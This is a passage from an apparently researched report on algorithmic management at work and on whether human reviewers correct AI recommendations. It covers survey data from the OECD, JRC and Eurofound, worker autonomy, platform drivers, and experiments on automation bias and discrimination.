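The last row assumes yes-or-no decisions, in which overriding a correct recommendation produces a wrong decision. On that assumption, there would have been 100 wrong decisions without any review, and all three reviewers increase that number. Reviewer A, for example, corrects 20 mistakes but adds 30. When a system is usually right, even a reviewer with some skill can easily do more harm than good, because there are many correct recommendations to override by accident.

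Whether A's review is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. If all 1,000 recommendations are dismissals, A saves 20 people from unfair dismissal and keeps 30 whom the employer had good grounds to dismiss. Her review is an improvement if an unfair dismissal is more than 1.5 times as bad as wrongly keeping someone. C saves 30 more people than A but also wrongly keeps 113 more, so C is preferable to A only if an unfair dismissal is more than about 3.8 times as bad. Statistics can't determine how serious each mistake is, and workers and employers are likely to judge it differently.

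A hit rate also says nothing about whether the people whose jobs are at stake got a hearing.

### Tests with planted errors

In ordinary work, employers often cannot tell which recommendations were wrong. Hoffman and colleagues could judge recruiters' exceptions by how long the new employees stayed, but a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. An employer can get around this by planting errors, which means adding to a reviewer's queue cases whose correct answers it already knows.

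Matthaios Mantzios, a user experience consultant who also works on European standards for the AI Act, describes a test of whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations in an opinion article for the Greek news site ot.gr. The employer mixes recommendations it knows to be wrong with correct ones, and decides beforehand how many of the wrong ones reviewers must find. Without the correct ones, a reviewer who rejected everything would seem perfect. Setting the pass mark in advance prevents the employer from calling any result a success.

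To test whether the warehouse manager catches errors, a planted case could use the file of a picker whose low score came from a scanner with a recorded fault. If the manager confirms the picker's dismissal, she has missed the error. The test has to stop before anyone receives a dismissal letter, so Mantzios recommends running it under safe conditions.

The test should also check whether each override changes the final decision. Mantzios points out that a button that records disagreement without changing the decision provides little oversight. With such a button, a reviewer could recognise and flag every planted error and still have no authority over the outcome. An employer that wants to measure both error recognition and authority should count an error as caught only if the final decision changes.

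After a poor result, Mantzios would first examine the reviewer's screen rather than order more training. Often, approving a recommendation takes one click, while rejecting it opens a second screen where the reviewer must choose a reason, write an explanation and sometimes get a colleague's approval. He suggests counting the steps needed to approve and to reject, and measuring the time available for each case. A reviewer with 60 cases an hour has one minute for each, so her failure to find the scanner's repair record may be due more to her workload than to her.

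The number of planted errors matters too. If there are only ten, a reviewer like A, who catches 20 per cent of errors on average, will miss all ten about one time in nine and appear not to be checking at all. If there are many, reviewers may notice and become unusually careful. The difficulty of the errors also matters, because everyone will score well if they are easy to spot. The most informative test would therefore run over several weeks, plant errors about as rarely as they really occur, and copy mistakes the system has made. Collecting enough cases to judge one reviewer could then take a long time, so employers may have to settle for results from a whole team.

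### The feeling of being in control

Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for the feeling of causing one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people how much control they felt over an outcome. Their answers may partly reflect what they think they ought to feel, or whether the outcome was good, so researchers have looked for a less direct measure.

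The best-known measure is intentional binding, which Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras described in 2002. Participants watched a moving clock hand and pressed a key whenever they liked. A tone followed a quarter of a second later. They then reported where the clock hand had been when they pressed the key or when they heard the tone. People placed the key press slightly later than it was and the tone slightly earlier, so the interval seemed shorter. When the researchers used a magnetic pulse to the brain to move a participant's finger, the two events seemed further apart instead. Many researchers concluded that the apparent shortening indicates a sense of agency.

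In 2012 Bruno Berberian and colleagues applied the method to automation. Participants supervised a simulated aircraft with different autopilot settings. The amount of binding varied with the level of automation and was related to how much control participants said they had. This suggests that designers could use the method to test whether people still feel that they are causing what an automated system does.

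Other experiments cast doubt on this interpretation. Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues (2019) used virtual reality to compare people who pressed a button with people who saw matching events without acting. Binding was equally strong in both cases, so it may reflect the perception that one event caused another, whether or not the person intended anything. John Dewey and Günther Knoblich (2014) found that binding was unrelated to people's own ratings of agency, which would be unexpected if both measured the same feeling. One possible explanation is that a feeling of agency has several parts, some of which people cannot easily report. Even then, it would be unclear which part binding measures and whether that part matters at work.

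The time scale is also a problem, because an action in these experiments has its effect within a second or so, while a recruiter who rejects a candidate may not see the consequences for months. Asking workers directly about their control is probably more useful in an office.

People can feel in control when they are not, like a delivery driver who never sees the jobs her app withholds. Others may have authority but feel powerless because nobody told them about it. Detecting both cases requires measuring what people can do as well as how much control they feel they have.

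### What employers, regulators and unions could find out

An employer is in the best position to measure how reviewers behave. It has records of overrides and the time spent on each case, or can request them from its supplier, and it can plant errors. It can also survey its staff, but they may hesitate to tell their employer that they ignore the software or that it could do their job. An outside researcher who reports only averages would probably get franker answers.

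A regulator with the power to demand records could compare employers, but the override rate would be a poor basis for comparison. If the regulator required reviewers to override at least 5 per cent of recommendations, a company could comply by employing people like reviewer B. Results from tests with planted errors would be harder to fake, particularly if the regulator supplied the cases so that companies could not choose easy ones. The regulator would still need to check whether overrides took effect.

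A union can ask its members to complete the WDQ or an algorithmic management questionnaire without the employer's permission. It could compare sites that use different software or, before negotiating over AI, find out which tasks members want to keep. Members can also pool their rotas, scores and pay records, which may reveal a pattern that no individual could see, such as who always works at the bar. But the union cannot calculate a hit rate without the employer's records and some way of knowing which recommendations were wrong. To do so, it needs a legal right to information or an agreement with the employer.

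### What to compare the result with

A low score on any of these measures shows that people lack agency, but showing that they have lost it requires a baseline. The survey by Shao and colleagues, for example, recorded how much human involvement workers and the experts each thought a task needed, but not how much workers had at the time. The results can therefore show where people might object to automation, but not whether anyone has lost agency.

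The best baseline is usually a measurement of the same workers before the employer introduced the system, together with measurements of similar workers who did not get it. Suppose autonomy in a warehouse averages 3.6 out of 5 before new software arrives and 3.2 a year later. In a similar warehouse without the software, it falls from 3.5 to 3.3 over the same year, perhaps because both warehouses had a new safety policy. One could then attribute 0.2 points of the first warehouse's 0.4-point fall to the software. Without the second warehouse, the estimate would have been twice as large. An employer that introduces software at different sites at different times, as the companies in the hiring study did, creates such a comparison as a by-product.

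Researchers also need to keep track of people who leave. If the pickers who most dislike the software resign, average reported autonomy may recover because those who remain mind it least. Following the same individuals helps, but researchers would have to survey those who left too.

When AI is used to make decisions about people, the new process should be compared with the managers who made those decisions before. If a supervisor used to dismiss pickers on a whim, an AI recommendation that a person reviews may give them a better hearing than they had. To make the comparison, an employer would need to test the old process on the same known cases before replacing it. Someone who believes that every worker has a right to a hearing can still object that the new process falls short of that standard, and this objection does not depend on how the old process performed.

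To measure a loss of agency, researchers need to record how much autonomy workers have before the software is introduced, and memories of how a job used to be are a poor substitute. Without that record, researchers have to compare workers with more and less algorithmic management at a single point in time, as Röttgen and colleagues did. They then cannot easily tell whether the software reduced workers' autonomy or whether employers introduced it in jobs that already had little.

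## Whether workers managed by software have less control

Workers whom software monitors and directs most closely report less control over their work than other workers do, but for most people under algorithmic management the difference is small. Most of the evidence comes from surveys that compare different workers at one point in time. These surveys measure how common the software is more reliably than how it affects workers.

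### How common algorithmic management is

The highest figures come from a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, summarised in the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* In the United States, 90 per cent said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The average across France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79 per cent, and the figure for Japan was 40 per cent. Over three quarters of the American managers said their firm had at least ten of the 15 tools on the OECD's list, while most Japanese firms that used any had only one.

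The countries differed especially in how many firms monitored workers' conversations and messages. In the United States, 55 per cent of firms did so, against 6 per cent in the European countries and 8 per cent in Japan, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a statement by TUAC, the trade union committee that advises the OECD.

In the Commission's Flash Eurobarometer of October 2026, 42 per cent of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies used AI or algorithmic management in some form, but far fewer seem to have used it to manage workers. According to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters*, 47 per cent of the users applied the tools to customer service, 36 per cent to monitoring performance and 30 per cent to logistics, planning and staff scheduling. dpa-AFX's *EU Survey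 Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026) gives the 36 per cent as a share of all the companies interviewed, which is probably a mistake, because 47 per cent of companies cannot use the tools for customer service if only 42 per cent use them at all. If the shares refer to users, about 15 per cent of all the companies monitored performance with the tools (0.42 × 0.36), and about 13 per cent used them for logistics, planning and scheduling.

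The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's research service, surveyed 70,316 workers by telephone across all 27 EU countries in late 2024 and early 2025. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

| What the software does | Share of EU employees |
|---|---|
| Records working hours | 37% |
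| Allocates shifts or working hours | 24% |
| Allocates tasks | 21% |
| Awards points or prizes for performance | 13% |
| Ranks workers against their colleagues | 12% |
| Gives instructions that workers must follow | 10% |
| Can cancel the shifts of workers with low ratings | 7% |
| Sets the pace of work | 5% |
| Allocates work according to customer ratings | 4% |

Eurofound, the EU agency that studies living and working conditions, obtained similar figures for tasks but not for hours in its European Working Conditions Survey 2024. The survey included over 36,600 face-to-face interviews in 35 countries, according to *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (Eurofound, 2026). In Eurofound's analysis of the survey, *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), 19 per cent of EU employees said a computer program monitored their performance, 18 per cent said one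 allocated their tasks, and 10 per cent said one determined their working hours.

In a survey of American workers by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez of Columbia University, over two thirds reported some digital monitoring and nearly 40 per cent said an algorithm assigned their tasks or schedules, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Need Better Data on Workplace AI*.

### Why the figures differ

Part of the gap comes from counting firms in one survey and workers in another. Suppose ten firms have 100 employees each, and eight of the firms each use scheduling software for 25 employees. An accurate survey of managers would find that 80 per cent of firms use algorithmic management, while an equally accurate survey of employees would find that it affects 20 per cent of workers.

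The definition matters at least as much. The OECD counts tools that only collect data about workers, so a shop where staff clock in electronically is an adopter even if a manager makes every decision. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues classify such tools as monitoring, and count something as algorithmic management only if an automatic system does a manager's job with little or no human input. The OECD attributes its high rates to its broad definition. A study by the research agency Visionary Analytics used a narrower definition and found that about a quarter of Europe's workplaces automate decisions that managers traditionally made, as Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews. That is less than a third of the OECD's European figure, even though both figures count workplaces rather than individual workers.

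Small differences in the wording of survey questions can also have large effects. The JRC's interviewers asked whether a digital device automatically allocated people's rosters or shifts, and 24 per cent of employees said yes. Eurofound's interviewers asked whether a computer program determined when people had to work, and Eurofound included those who said it did so to "some extent". An employee whose manager writes the rota and sends it through an app might say yes to the JRC's question and no to Eurofound's. When Eurofound included the self-employed, the shares for monitoring and task allocation fell to 17 and 16 per cent, according to its report *A new world of work*.

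UNI Europa, a federation of service workers' unions, reports in *Algorithmic management* that 34 per cent of respondents to its survey could not say whether their workplace used software to manage workers. Most respondents worked in information technology and telecommunications, so workers in other sectors may be better or worse informed. Managers are more likely to know which software the firm has bought, but they may not know how strictly each team follows it.

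The worker surveys are therefore the better guide to how many people algorithmic management affects, although they may miss some cases. They suggest that it is common in the EU but far from universal, and that it is probably growing. In an exploratory survey described in the Joint Research Centre's *Algorithmic management and digital monitoring of work*, 4 per cent of German workers and 11 per cent of Spanish workers followed automated instructions. In the later survey, the shares were 7 and 13 per cent, though some of the increase may come from the change in survey method.

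### How much less control workers report

Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues measured autonomy by asking employees about the order, method and speed of their work. They grouped the employees by the combination of monitoring and algorithmic management they reported. In one combination, typical of offices, software monitors what people do on their computers and rates their performance. In another, typical of transport and factories, software tracks people physically, for example through sensors or their vehicles, and directs their work.

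The table compares each group with employees who use digital tools but report neither monitoring nor algorithmic management. The differences are in standard deviations, which measure how much people typically vary.

| Group | Share of employees | Difference in autonomy | Difference in autonomy after adjustment | Difference in stress after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forms of monitoring and management at once | 2% | −0.32 | −0.30 | +0.18 |
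| Physical tracking and direction | 7% | −0.14 | −0.11 | +0.08 |
| Computer monitoring and rating | 9% | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Other combinations | 42% | −0.08 | −0.05 | +0.04 |
| No digital tools at all | 6% | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.07 |

The adjustment accounts for differences in country, sector, occupation, age, sex, pay, length of service, union representation, firm size and country of birth. If autonomy follows a bell curve, a difference of 0.30 means that the average worker in the first group has less autonomy than about 62 per cent of the comparison group, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. For physical tracking and direction, the figure is about 54 per cent. For computer monitoring and rating, the adjusted difference could be due to chance.

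The loss of control is therefore clearest among 2 per cent of EU workers, which is still three or four million people. Other things also restrict workers, as employees without any digital tools reported less autonomy than those whom software tracks and directs. Even with all the adjustments, the researchers' model explained only 3.4 per cent of the variation in autonomy, so most of it depends on things the model does not include.

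Employees subject to every form of monitoring and management earned about half a standard deviation less than the comparison group, but this gap vanished after adjustment for the kinds of people and jobs in the group. The gap in autonomy hardly changed, so it is harder to explain that way. However, the occupational groups were very broad. A train driver and a forklift operator at the same transport company would count as having the same occupation, although their freedom at work differs for reasons unrelated to software.

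*Job quality and the platformisation of regular work* (2026), a later JRC paper, found that some combinations of monitoring and algorithmic management go with less autonomy and more intense work, but almost only in Central and Eastern Europe. In Western Europe, job quality was generally neither better nor worse where they were used. The paper attributes the difference to labour market institutions, such as the rules and bodies that limit how employers use software. This fits Parker and Grote's argument that technology does not determine the quality of a job. But the contrast cannot show that institutions are the reason, because countries also differ in what people do at work and which jobs employers automate.

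Good institutions may not protect everyone either. The Foundation for European Progressive Studies and several think tanks surveyed over 6,000 union members in Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland for *Computer in command* (2024). In sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing, 76 per cent experienced at least one form of algorithmic management. Those who did reported less autonomy, more work and more stress. Unions are strong in all four countries, but the survey concentrated on sectors where software controls work closely. Even if the average effect across Western Europe is neutral, workers in particular warehouses and call centres could therefore have lost control over their work.

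### Scheduling, tasks, monitoring, ratings and discipline

Algorithmic management covers several functions, and a worker may welcome one and resent another. Eurofound examined separately how three of these functions relate to job strain, which it defines as job demands that exceed a worker's resources. This resembles Karasek's idea of strain, but resources include support at work as well as control, so strain can rise without any loss of control.

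Monitoring had the worst results. Employees whose performance was monitored by software reported higher demands and fewer resources. Those who also had strained jobs were more exhausted, had more conflict between work and family, and were less engaged than monitoring or job strain alone would predict, although Eurofound describes this extra effect as small. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid and colleagues, 2023), which combined results from 94 samples of workers, also found that monitoring was associated with slightly more stress (a correlation of 0.11). It found no clear link with performance.

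Neither result is mainly about discretion. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues examined discretion directly and found a correlation of only −0.04 between autonomy and each of three types of monitoring (location, computer activity and time). A monitored worker can still choose her methods. She may choose more cautiously because a program records every pause, but asking whether she can decide the order of her tasks would not reveal this.

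Automated scheduling was also associated with more strain. Yet among employees whose jobs were already strained, Eurofound found marginally significant signs that it slightly reduced the harm to their well-being. If the effect is real, one explanation could be that software gives people more regular hours than an overworked supervisor does. Scheduling software may also take little freedom from workers whose managers already chose their shifts. In the JRC survey, the measure that includes automatic shifts and instructions had a correlation of only −0.03 with workers' flexibility over their hours.

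Automated task allocation had the weakest link with strain and neither relieved nor worsened its effects, but it was the function most closely associated with changes in the job itself. Employees who were assigned tasks by software were more likely to say that technology had created new tasks for them and removed others, and that they had more contact with colleagues. Whether they gained or lost control would depend on which tasks were removed, since a warehouse picker might be glad to lose paperwork but not the planning of her route.

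Evidence on ratings is thinner. In the JRC survey, automatic rankings, rewards and customer ratings together had a correlation of −0.04 with autonomy and practically none with stress. These figures are averages over very different uses, from a friendly sales competition to a score used to decide who gets work.

The surveys report almost no separate results for discipline. The OECD found that fewer firms had tools that sanction poor performance (14 per cent) than tools that reward good performance (23 per cent). Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues asked whether low ratings could lead to cancelled shifts, but analysed the answers together with those on rankings and rewards. A separate result for autonomy would still not measure the risk of dismissal, just as the home-care worker's score did not.

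### Finding out whether software is the cause

Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues warn that their analysis does not establish causes. Differences between jobs could create a large gap in autonomy even if software had no effect at all. Suppose workers in routine jobs rate their autonomy at 2.5 out of 5 and workers in varied jobs rate theirs at 4, with or without software. Employers install it mainly in routine jobs, so that 40 of 50 workers under algorithmic management have such jobs, compared with 10 of 50 other workers. The averages are then:

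- with software: (40 × 2.5 + 10 × 4) ÷ 50 = 2.8
- without software: (10 × 2.5 + 40 × 4) ÷ 50 = 3.7

A survey would find a gap of 0.9 points, and all of it would come from employers' choice of where to install the software.

A survey could also miss a real loss of control. Eurofound notes that legal requirements may be a reason for monitoring in finance and transport. If a bank has to monitor traders who had a great deal of freedom, they may lose some of it and still report more autonomy than the average worker. Exhaustion may also make workers pay more attention to how closely software monitors them, which would make monitoring seem more exhausting than it is.

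Following the same people over time removes some of these problems. Researchers can describe the autonomy of worker *i* in year *t* as

autonomy(*i*, *t*) = *a*(*i*) + *b*(*t*) + *c* × software(*i*, *t*) + error

*a*(*i*) stands for everything about the worker and her job that stays the same, such as whether the job is routine, and *b*(*t*) for changes that affect everybody in a given year. Software is 1 in years when a program manages her work and 0 in other years, so *c* is the effect of software management on autonomy. When the researchers look only at changes in each worker's autonomy, *a*(*i*) drops out, so a job that was always routine can't distort the result. In the earlier example of the two warehouses, *c* would be −0.2.

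This method fails if something else changes in the workplaces that get the software. An employer might introduce it in the same month that it cuts a tenth of the staff, and workers could lose control because they are short of colleagues. Assigning the software at random avoids this problem. A company with 40 depots could draw lots to introduce scheduling software in ten, monitoring software in another ten and both in a further ten, leaving the last ten unchanged. It would then learn the effect of each function and whether they do more harm together. Drawing lots among depots is better than among workers, because colleagues at the same depot share shifts and would notice the difference.

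Experiments can also compare ways of using software. In *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (2018), Williams, Lambert, Kesavan and colleagues describe an experiment in 28 Gap clothing stores in the United States. Randomly chosen stores made several changes at once, including more regular shifts and an app that let staff swap shifts without a manager. Sales rose by about 7 per cent compared with the other stores, though the app's own effect is unknown. The experiment still gives some support to Parker and Grote's view that employers can give staff more say over their hours without losing money. The OECD experiment in three German firms that Aloisi and De Stefano cite also concerned how employers introduce technology, in this case through consultation, rather than the effect of algorithmic management itself.

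Fernandez Macias (2026), who also worked on the JRC survey, argues that digitisation has greatly intensified work and eroded workers' autonomy. This could be true even though the survey found mostly small differences between workers with and without algorithmic management. If computers have led employers to standardise work throughout the economy, both groups will have lost autonomy, and comparing them, even in a good experiment, would understate the total loss. Testing this requires surveys that repeat the same questions over decades, and it is difficult to separate the effect of computers from that of other changes over the same period.

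### Drivers and couriers who choose their hours

Platform work makes up 2 to 5 per cent of EU employment, according to Eurofound, but it is where people disagree most about whether workers managed by algorithms are free. Drivers and couriers can usually log in when they like, which few employees can do. Once they log in, the platform sets the prices, chooses which jobs to offer and keeps their ratings.

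There is good evidence that drivers value choosing when they work. *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier, Rossi and colleagues, 2019) used Uber's records to estimate the lowest pay each driver would accept at different times. This minimum changed a great deal from hour to hour, as it would if people drove around childcare or another job. The researchers estimated that drivers' gain, meaning their earnings above that minimum, was more than twice what it would be in less flexible work. Some of the researchers had worked for Uber, but they based their conclusion on when people drove, not on what they said. It also fits the account of Shaf Hussain, the London courier who preferred an app to a human boss.

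Cameron (2024) argues in *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* that ride-hailing apps keep drivers working by offering them constant but limited choices, such as whether to accept the next trip. Drivers feel skilful and in control when they make these choices, but the company decides what the options are.

Pay rates can also limit workers' control over their hours, even when nobody orders them to work at a particular time. Suppose a driver needs 600 euros a week and can earn 24 euros an hour on busy evenings or 12 euros at other times. She can earn this in 25 hours if she works only in the evenings, but needs 50 hours if she keeps her evenings free for her children. A driver with another income, who needs only 100 euros, could avoid evenings by working about four extra hours. This difference may be why some drivers say the app gives them freedom while others using the same app feel trapped.

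Both groups of researchers could be right, because they ask different questions. Chen and colleagues compare platform work with fixed shifts at the same pay, and find that drivers would lose a lot if they had to work those shifts. Cameron asks who sets the terms on which drivers choose, and a driver who loves her flexible hours may have no influence over those terms.

In the JRC survey, self-employed workers who experienced every form of monitoring and algorithmic management reported about as much autonomy and flexibility as other self-employed people, but they were more stressed than average, by 0.19 standard deviations. Many of them may not work through platforms, but the result suggests that workers closely controlled by software can still have an ordinary amount of discretion in their daily work.

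Conditions also depend on the type of platform. Wood, Martindale and Burchell found in *Beyond the ‘Gig Economy’* that people who work remotely through platforms, such as freelance designers, had better pay, more flexibility and more influence over how they did their jobs than people who do local work such as deliveries. A platform may still record a remote programmer's screen, even if she chooses her own clients and methods. In a survey for Eurofound's *Algorithmic control* (2026), 43 per cent of online platform workers were under what the agency calls comprehensive control.

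### Managers' own discretion

Managers seem mostly pleased with algorithmic management. In the OECD survey, 60 per cent of those who used the tools said their decisions had improved. They attributed this to better information, faster decisions and more autonomy. More autonomy makes sense for a manager who can now see figures she used to wait for head office to send, though it would be surprising if the software were taking over her work.

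Nearly two thirds of the same managers had at least one concern about the tools, which fits less well with greater autonomy. Twenty-eight per cent said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision was wrong, and 27 per cent could not follow the software's logic, which leaves them little basis for overruling it.

The OECD surveyed mid-level managers, and people below them may have a different experience. In a chain of shops, for example, each supervisor might write the rota for her own team and decide who can swap shifts until the chain introduces scheduling software. The software then writes the rota, and the area manager can see which shops depart from it. The area manager gains information and more power to act on it, but the supervisor loses a decision she used to make and may have to defend any change, like the recruiting director whom Lee and colleagues interviewed. A survey of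 area managers would therefore show a gain in discretion, while a survey of supervisors might show a loss.

The JRC survey does not show whether managers who are themselves managed by software have less control. Managers reported an average of 0.90 forms of algorithmic management each, slightly fewer than the 0.95 for all employees. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues caution that it is unclear whether managers meant software that manages them or software they use to manage others. Future surveys would need separate questions about the two, and a question about which decisions managers can still make without permission.

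## Whether human reviewers correct AI decisions

Rules that require human review of AI decisions assume that the reviewer will notice when the software is wrong and overrule it. Experiments give this assumption only limited support. Reviewers catch obvious mistakes more often than subtle ones, and they also reject correct recommendations and add their own biases. Experts may do better when they review the kind of work they normally do, but few studies have tested this, and even experts can correct little when they have more cases than they have time to read.

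### Green's critique of oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) studied 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty of them restrict decisions that software makes alone. Fourteen stress that officials are free to depart from the algorithm, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement.

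Green argues that people mostly cannot correct an algorithm's mistakes, although policies requiring human oversight let agencies use risky algorithms on the grounds that they can. In the research he reviews, people had trouble telling good predictions from bad ones, so they rejected accurate advice and followed inaccurate advice. In several parts of the United States, judges often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, which raised the number in detention. The judges were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

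Human reviewers struggle to correct algorithms partly because the task is hard. An agency usually buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to find its errors. Green thinks judging a prediction can be harder than making one. In the studies he cites, the usual remedies did little. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more, and automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to check.

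Human reviewers can make an AI system look safe even when they do not correct its mistakes, which Green calls a false sense of security. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised its algorithm for sorting jobseekers as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when people raised concerns. An agency can take credit when the system works and blame the reviewer when it fails, which puts the reviewer in Elish's moral crumple zone.

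In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green finds the judgment contradictory, because a score that never changes a sentence is useless, and one that does needs a better safeguard than the judge's discretion. The same objection applies to an employer who calls its dismissal software "only advisory".

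People do sometimes catch errors. Green himself mentions staff at a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of a screening tool's mistakes. Review also has purposes besides accuracy, such as giving the warehouse picker a hearing. That is a good reason to keep the manager, but it doesn't justify trusting the software more.

Green does not want to leave decisions to algorithms alone. He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should justify in writing why it suits the decision, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then get public approval. The Allegheny case is the kind of evidence he would ask an agency to produce, so it is a weaker objection than it seems. Before a warehouse following his approach used scores to dismiss anyone, it would have to show that its managers notice when faulty scanners distort them.

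### An experiment with 2,784 reviewers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, though its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. One of its examples is a randomised experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

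Each participant checked ten tables. The researchers scored only the last seven, four of which came with a wrong suggestion. They randomly varied whether people who rejected a suggestion had to enter the right figure, whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, and whether the most accurate tenth of participants would earn a bonus.

People who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer suggestions and accepted more wrong ones. The *International AI Safety Report* cites this result as evidence that people correct AI less when it takes more effort. But these participants also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so they were no less accurate overall. They handled 68 per cent of suggestions correctly, against 66 per cent in the other group, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical model. The extra work seems to have made people less likely to disagree, but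 no worse at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones. Even so, a manager who has to write a report every time she cancels a dismissal may let more unfair ones through.

Neither group did well. Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, so someone who rejected them all without looking would have been right 57 per cent of the time.

People caught some kinds of error far more often than others. They caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of errors that required them to apply a rule explained in the instructions. Similarly, the warehouse manager might notice an impossible productivity score but miss a plausible one that leaves out the weeks a picker spent training a colleague.

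Attitudes to AI mattered more than the bonus or the first three suggestions, which made no real difference. Among the participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those who liked AI and automation missed more errors. Sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. An employer could consider this when choosing reviewers, but a company that has just bought an AI system may prefer to choose people who are enthusiastic about it.

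This was a short paid task in which most of the scored suggestions were wrong and nobody's job was at stake. It cannot show how often reviewers who have come to expect the software to be right would miss an error that occurs once in 50 cases.

### Recruiters and lenders with biased advice

Discrimination is harder to catch than a wrong figure because it may show only as a pattern across many decisions. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment for the Joint Research Centre on whether professionals would prevent discrimination. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

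The researchers recruited members of the public as applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much to repay someone who had lent them money. The researchers trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. A "fair" version used neither.

Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, either alone or with advice from one of the versions. Their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers warned those advised by the generic version that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

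The professionals followed the generic version as often as the fair one. Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that they did so 55 per cent of the time, hardly more than the 50 per cent expected from choosing at random. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team that ran the project, had reported earlier that the professionals largely ignored the advice. They were therefore not simply approving the AI's recommendations, but their review did not prevent the generic version's discrimination. The fair version reduced gender bias in their choices, but bias by nationality remained, with Germans and Italians tending to prefer applicants from their own country.

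A reviewer can fail by following a biased recommendation or by overruling a fair one. An employer that watched only for automation bias would miss the second kind of error.

How participants were paid may explain part of the result. They were rewarded for picking strong performers but not for treating applicants equally. In later interviews, they said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. The experiment is good evidence that the presence of a human reviewer is not enough to prevent discrimination. It is weaker evidence about reviewers whose employer has told them to look for discrimination and judges them on whether they find it. Participants also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such guidance, along with data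 that show reviewers how they have been deciding, but the experiment tested neither.

Other studies of hiring have found different levels of deference to AI. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had online participants choose job applicants with help from a simulated AI system. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants chose applicants of different races at about the same rate. When the system favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time. The European professionals may have deferred less because they knew the field, or because they were asked to record their own preferences before seeing any advice.

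*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) reports better results for human review. Recruiters treated men and women more fairly than an algorithm did alone, and recruiters who worked with the algorithm were the fairest. More deliberation also helped. Human review can therefore reduce bias in some conditions, but an arrangement that reduces gender bias in one company may not reduce nationality bias in another.

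These researchers could measure bias because they had built it into the advice or could compare groups of applicants. An employer would find it harder to tell whether one recruiter corrected one unfair recommendation. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that hiring often has no agreed correct outcome. EU courts decide whether treatment is discriminatory largely from its context, and have relied less on statistics. Without a correct answer to compare with, it is difficult to prove that a recruiter gave in to the software instead of agreeing with it for good reasons.

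### Whether people and AI decide better together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The shortfall was a little under a quarter of a standard deviation. Supporters of review often say that a combination should do better than either alone because people and AI have different strengths, but the average result does not support this.

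The combination of people and AI performed worse in tasks that involved a decision and better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. It outperformed both people alone and AI alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding people made the AI's results worse when the AI was better. People seem to have been better at judging when to trust the AI's advice in tasks they were good at.

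The meta-analysis compared each combination of human and AI with the better of the two, so its results do not imply that better models may lead to poorer outcomes, which Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) infer from them in *Humanwashing*. Suppose a recruiter is right in 80 per cent of cases, her software in 75 per cent, and the two together in 83 per cent. Her employer then buys software that is right in 92 per cent, and together they reach 88 per cent, which is worse than the new software alone but better than the recruiter and the old software together.

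| | Recruiter alone | Software alone | Together | Together, compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 80% | 75% | 83% | +3 points |
| New software | 80% | 92% | 88% | −4 points |

The recruiter now makes the software's decisions less accurate, but applicants still get more accurate decisions than before. The figures are invented, but they show why better software weakens the argument that human review improves accuracy. This fits what Hoffman and colleagues found about recruiters who overruled a hiring test.

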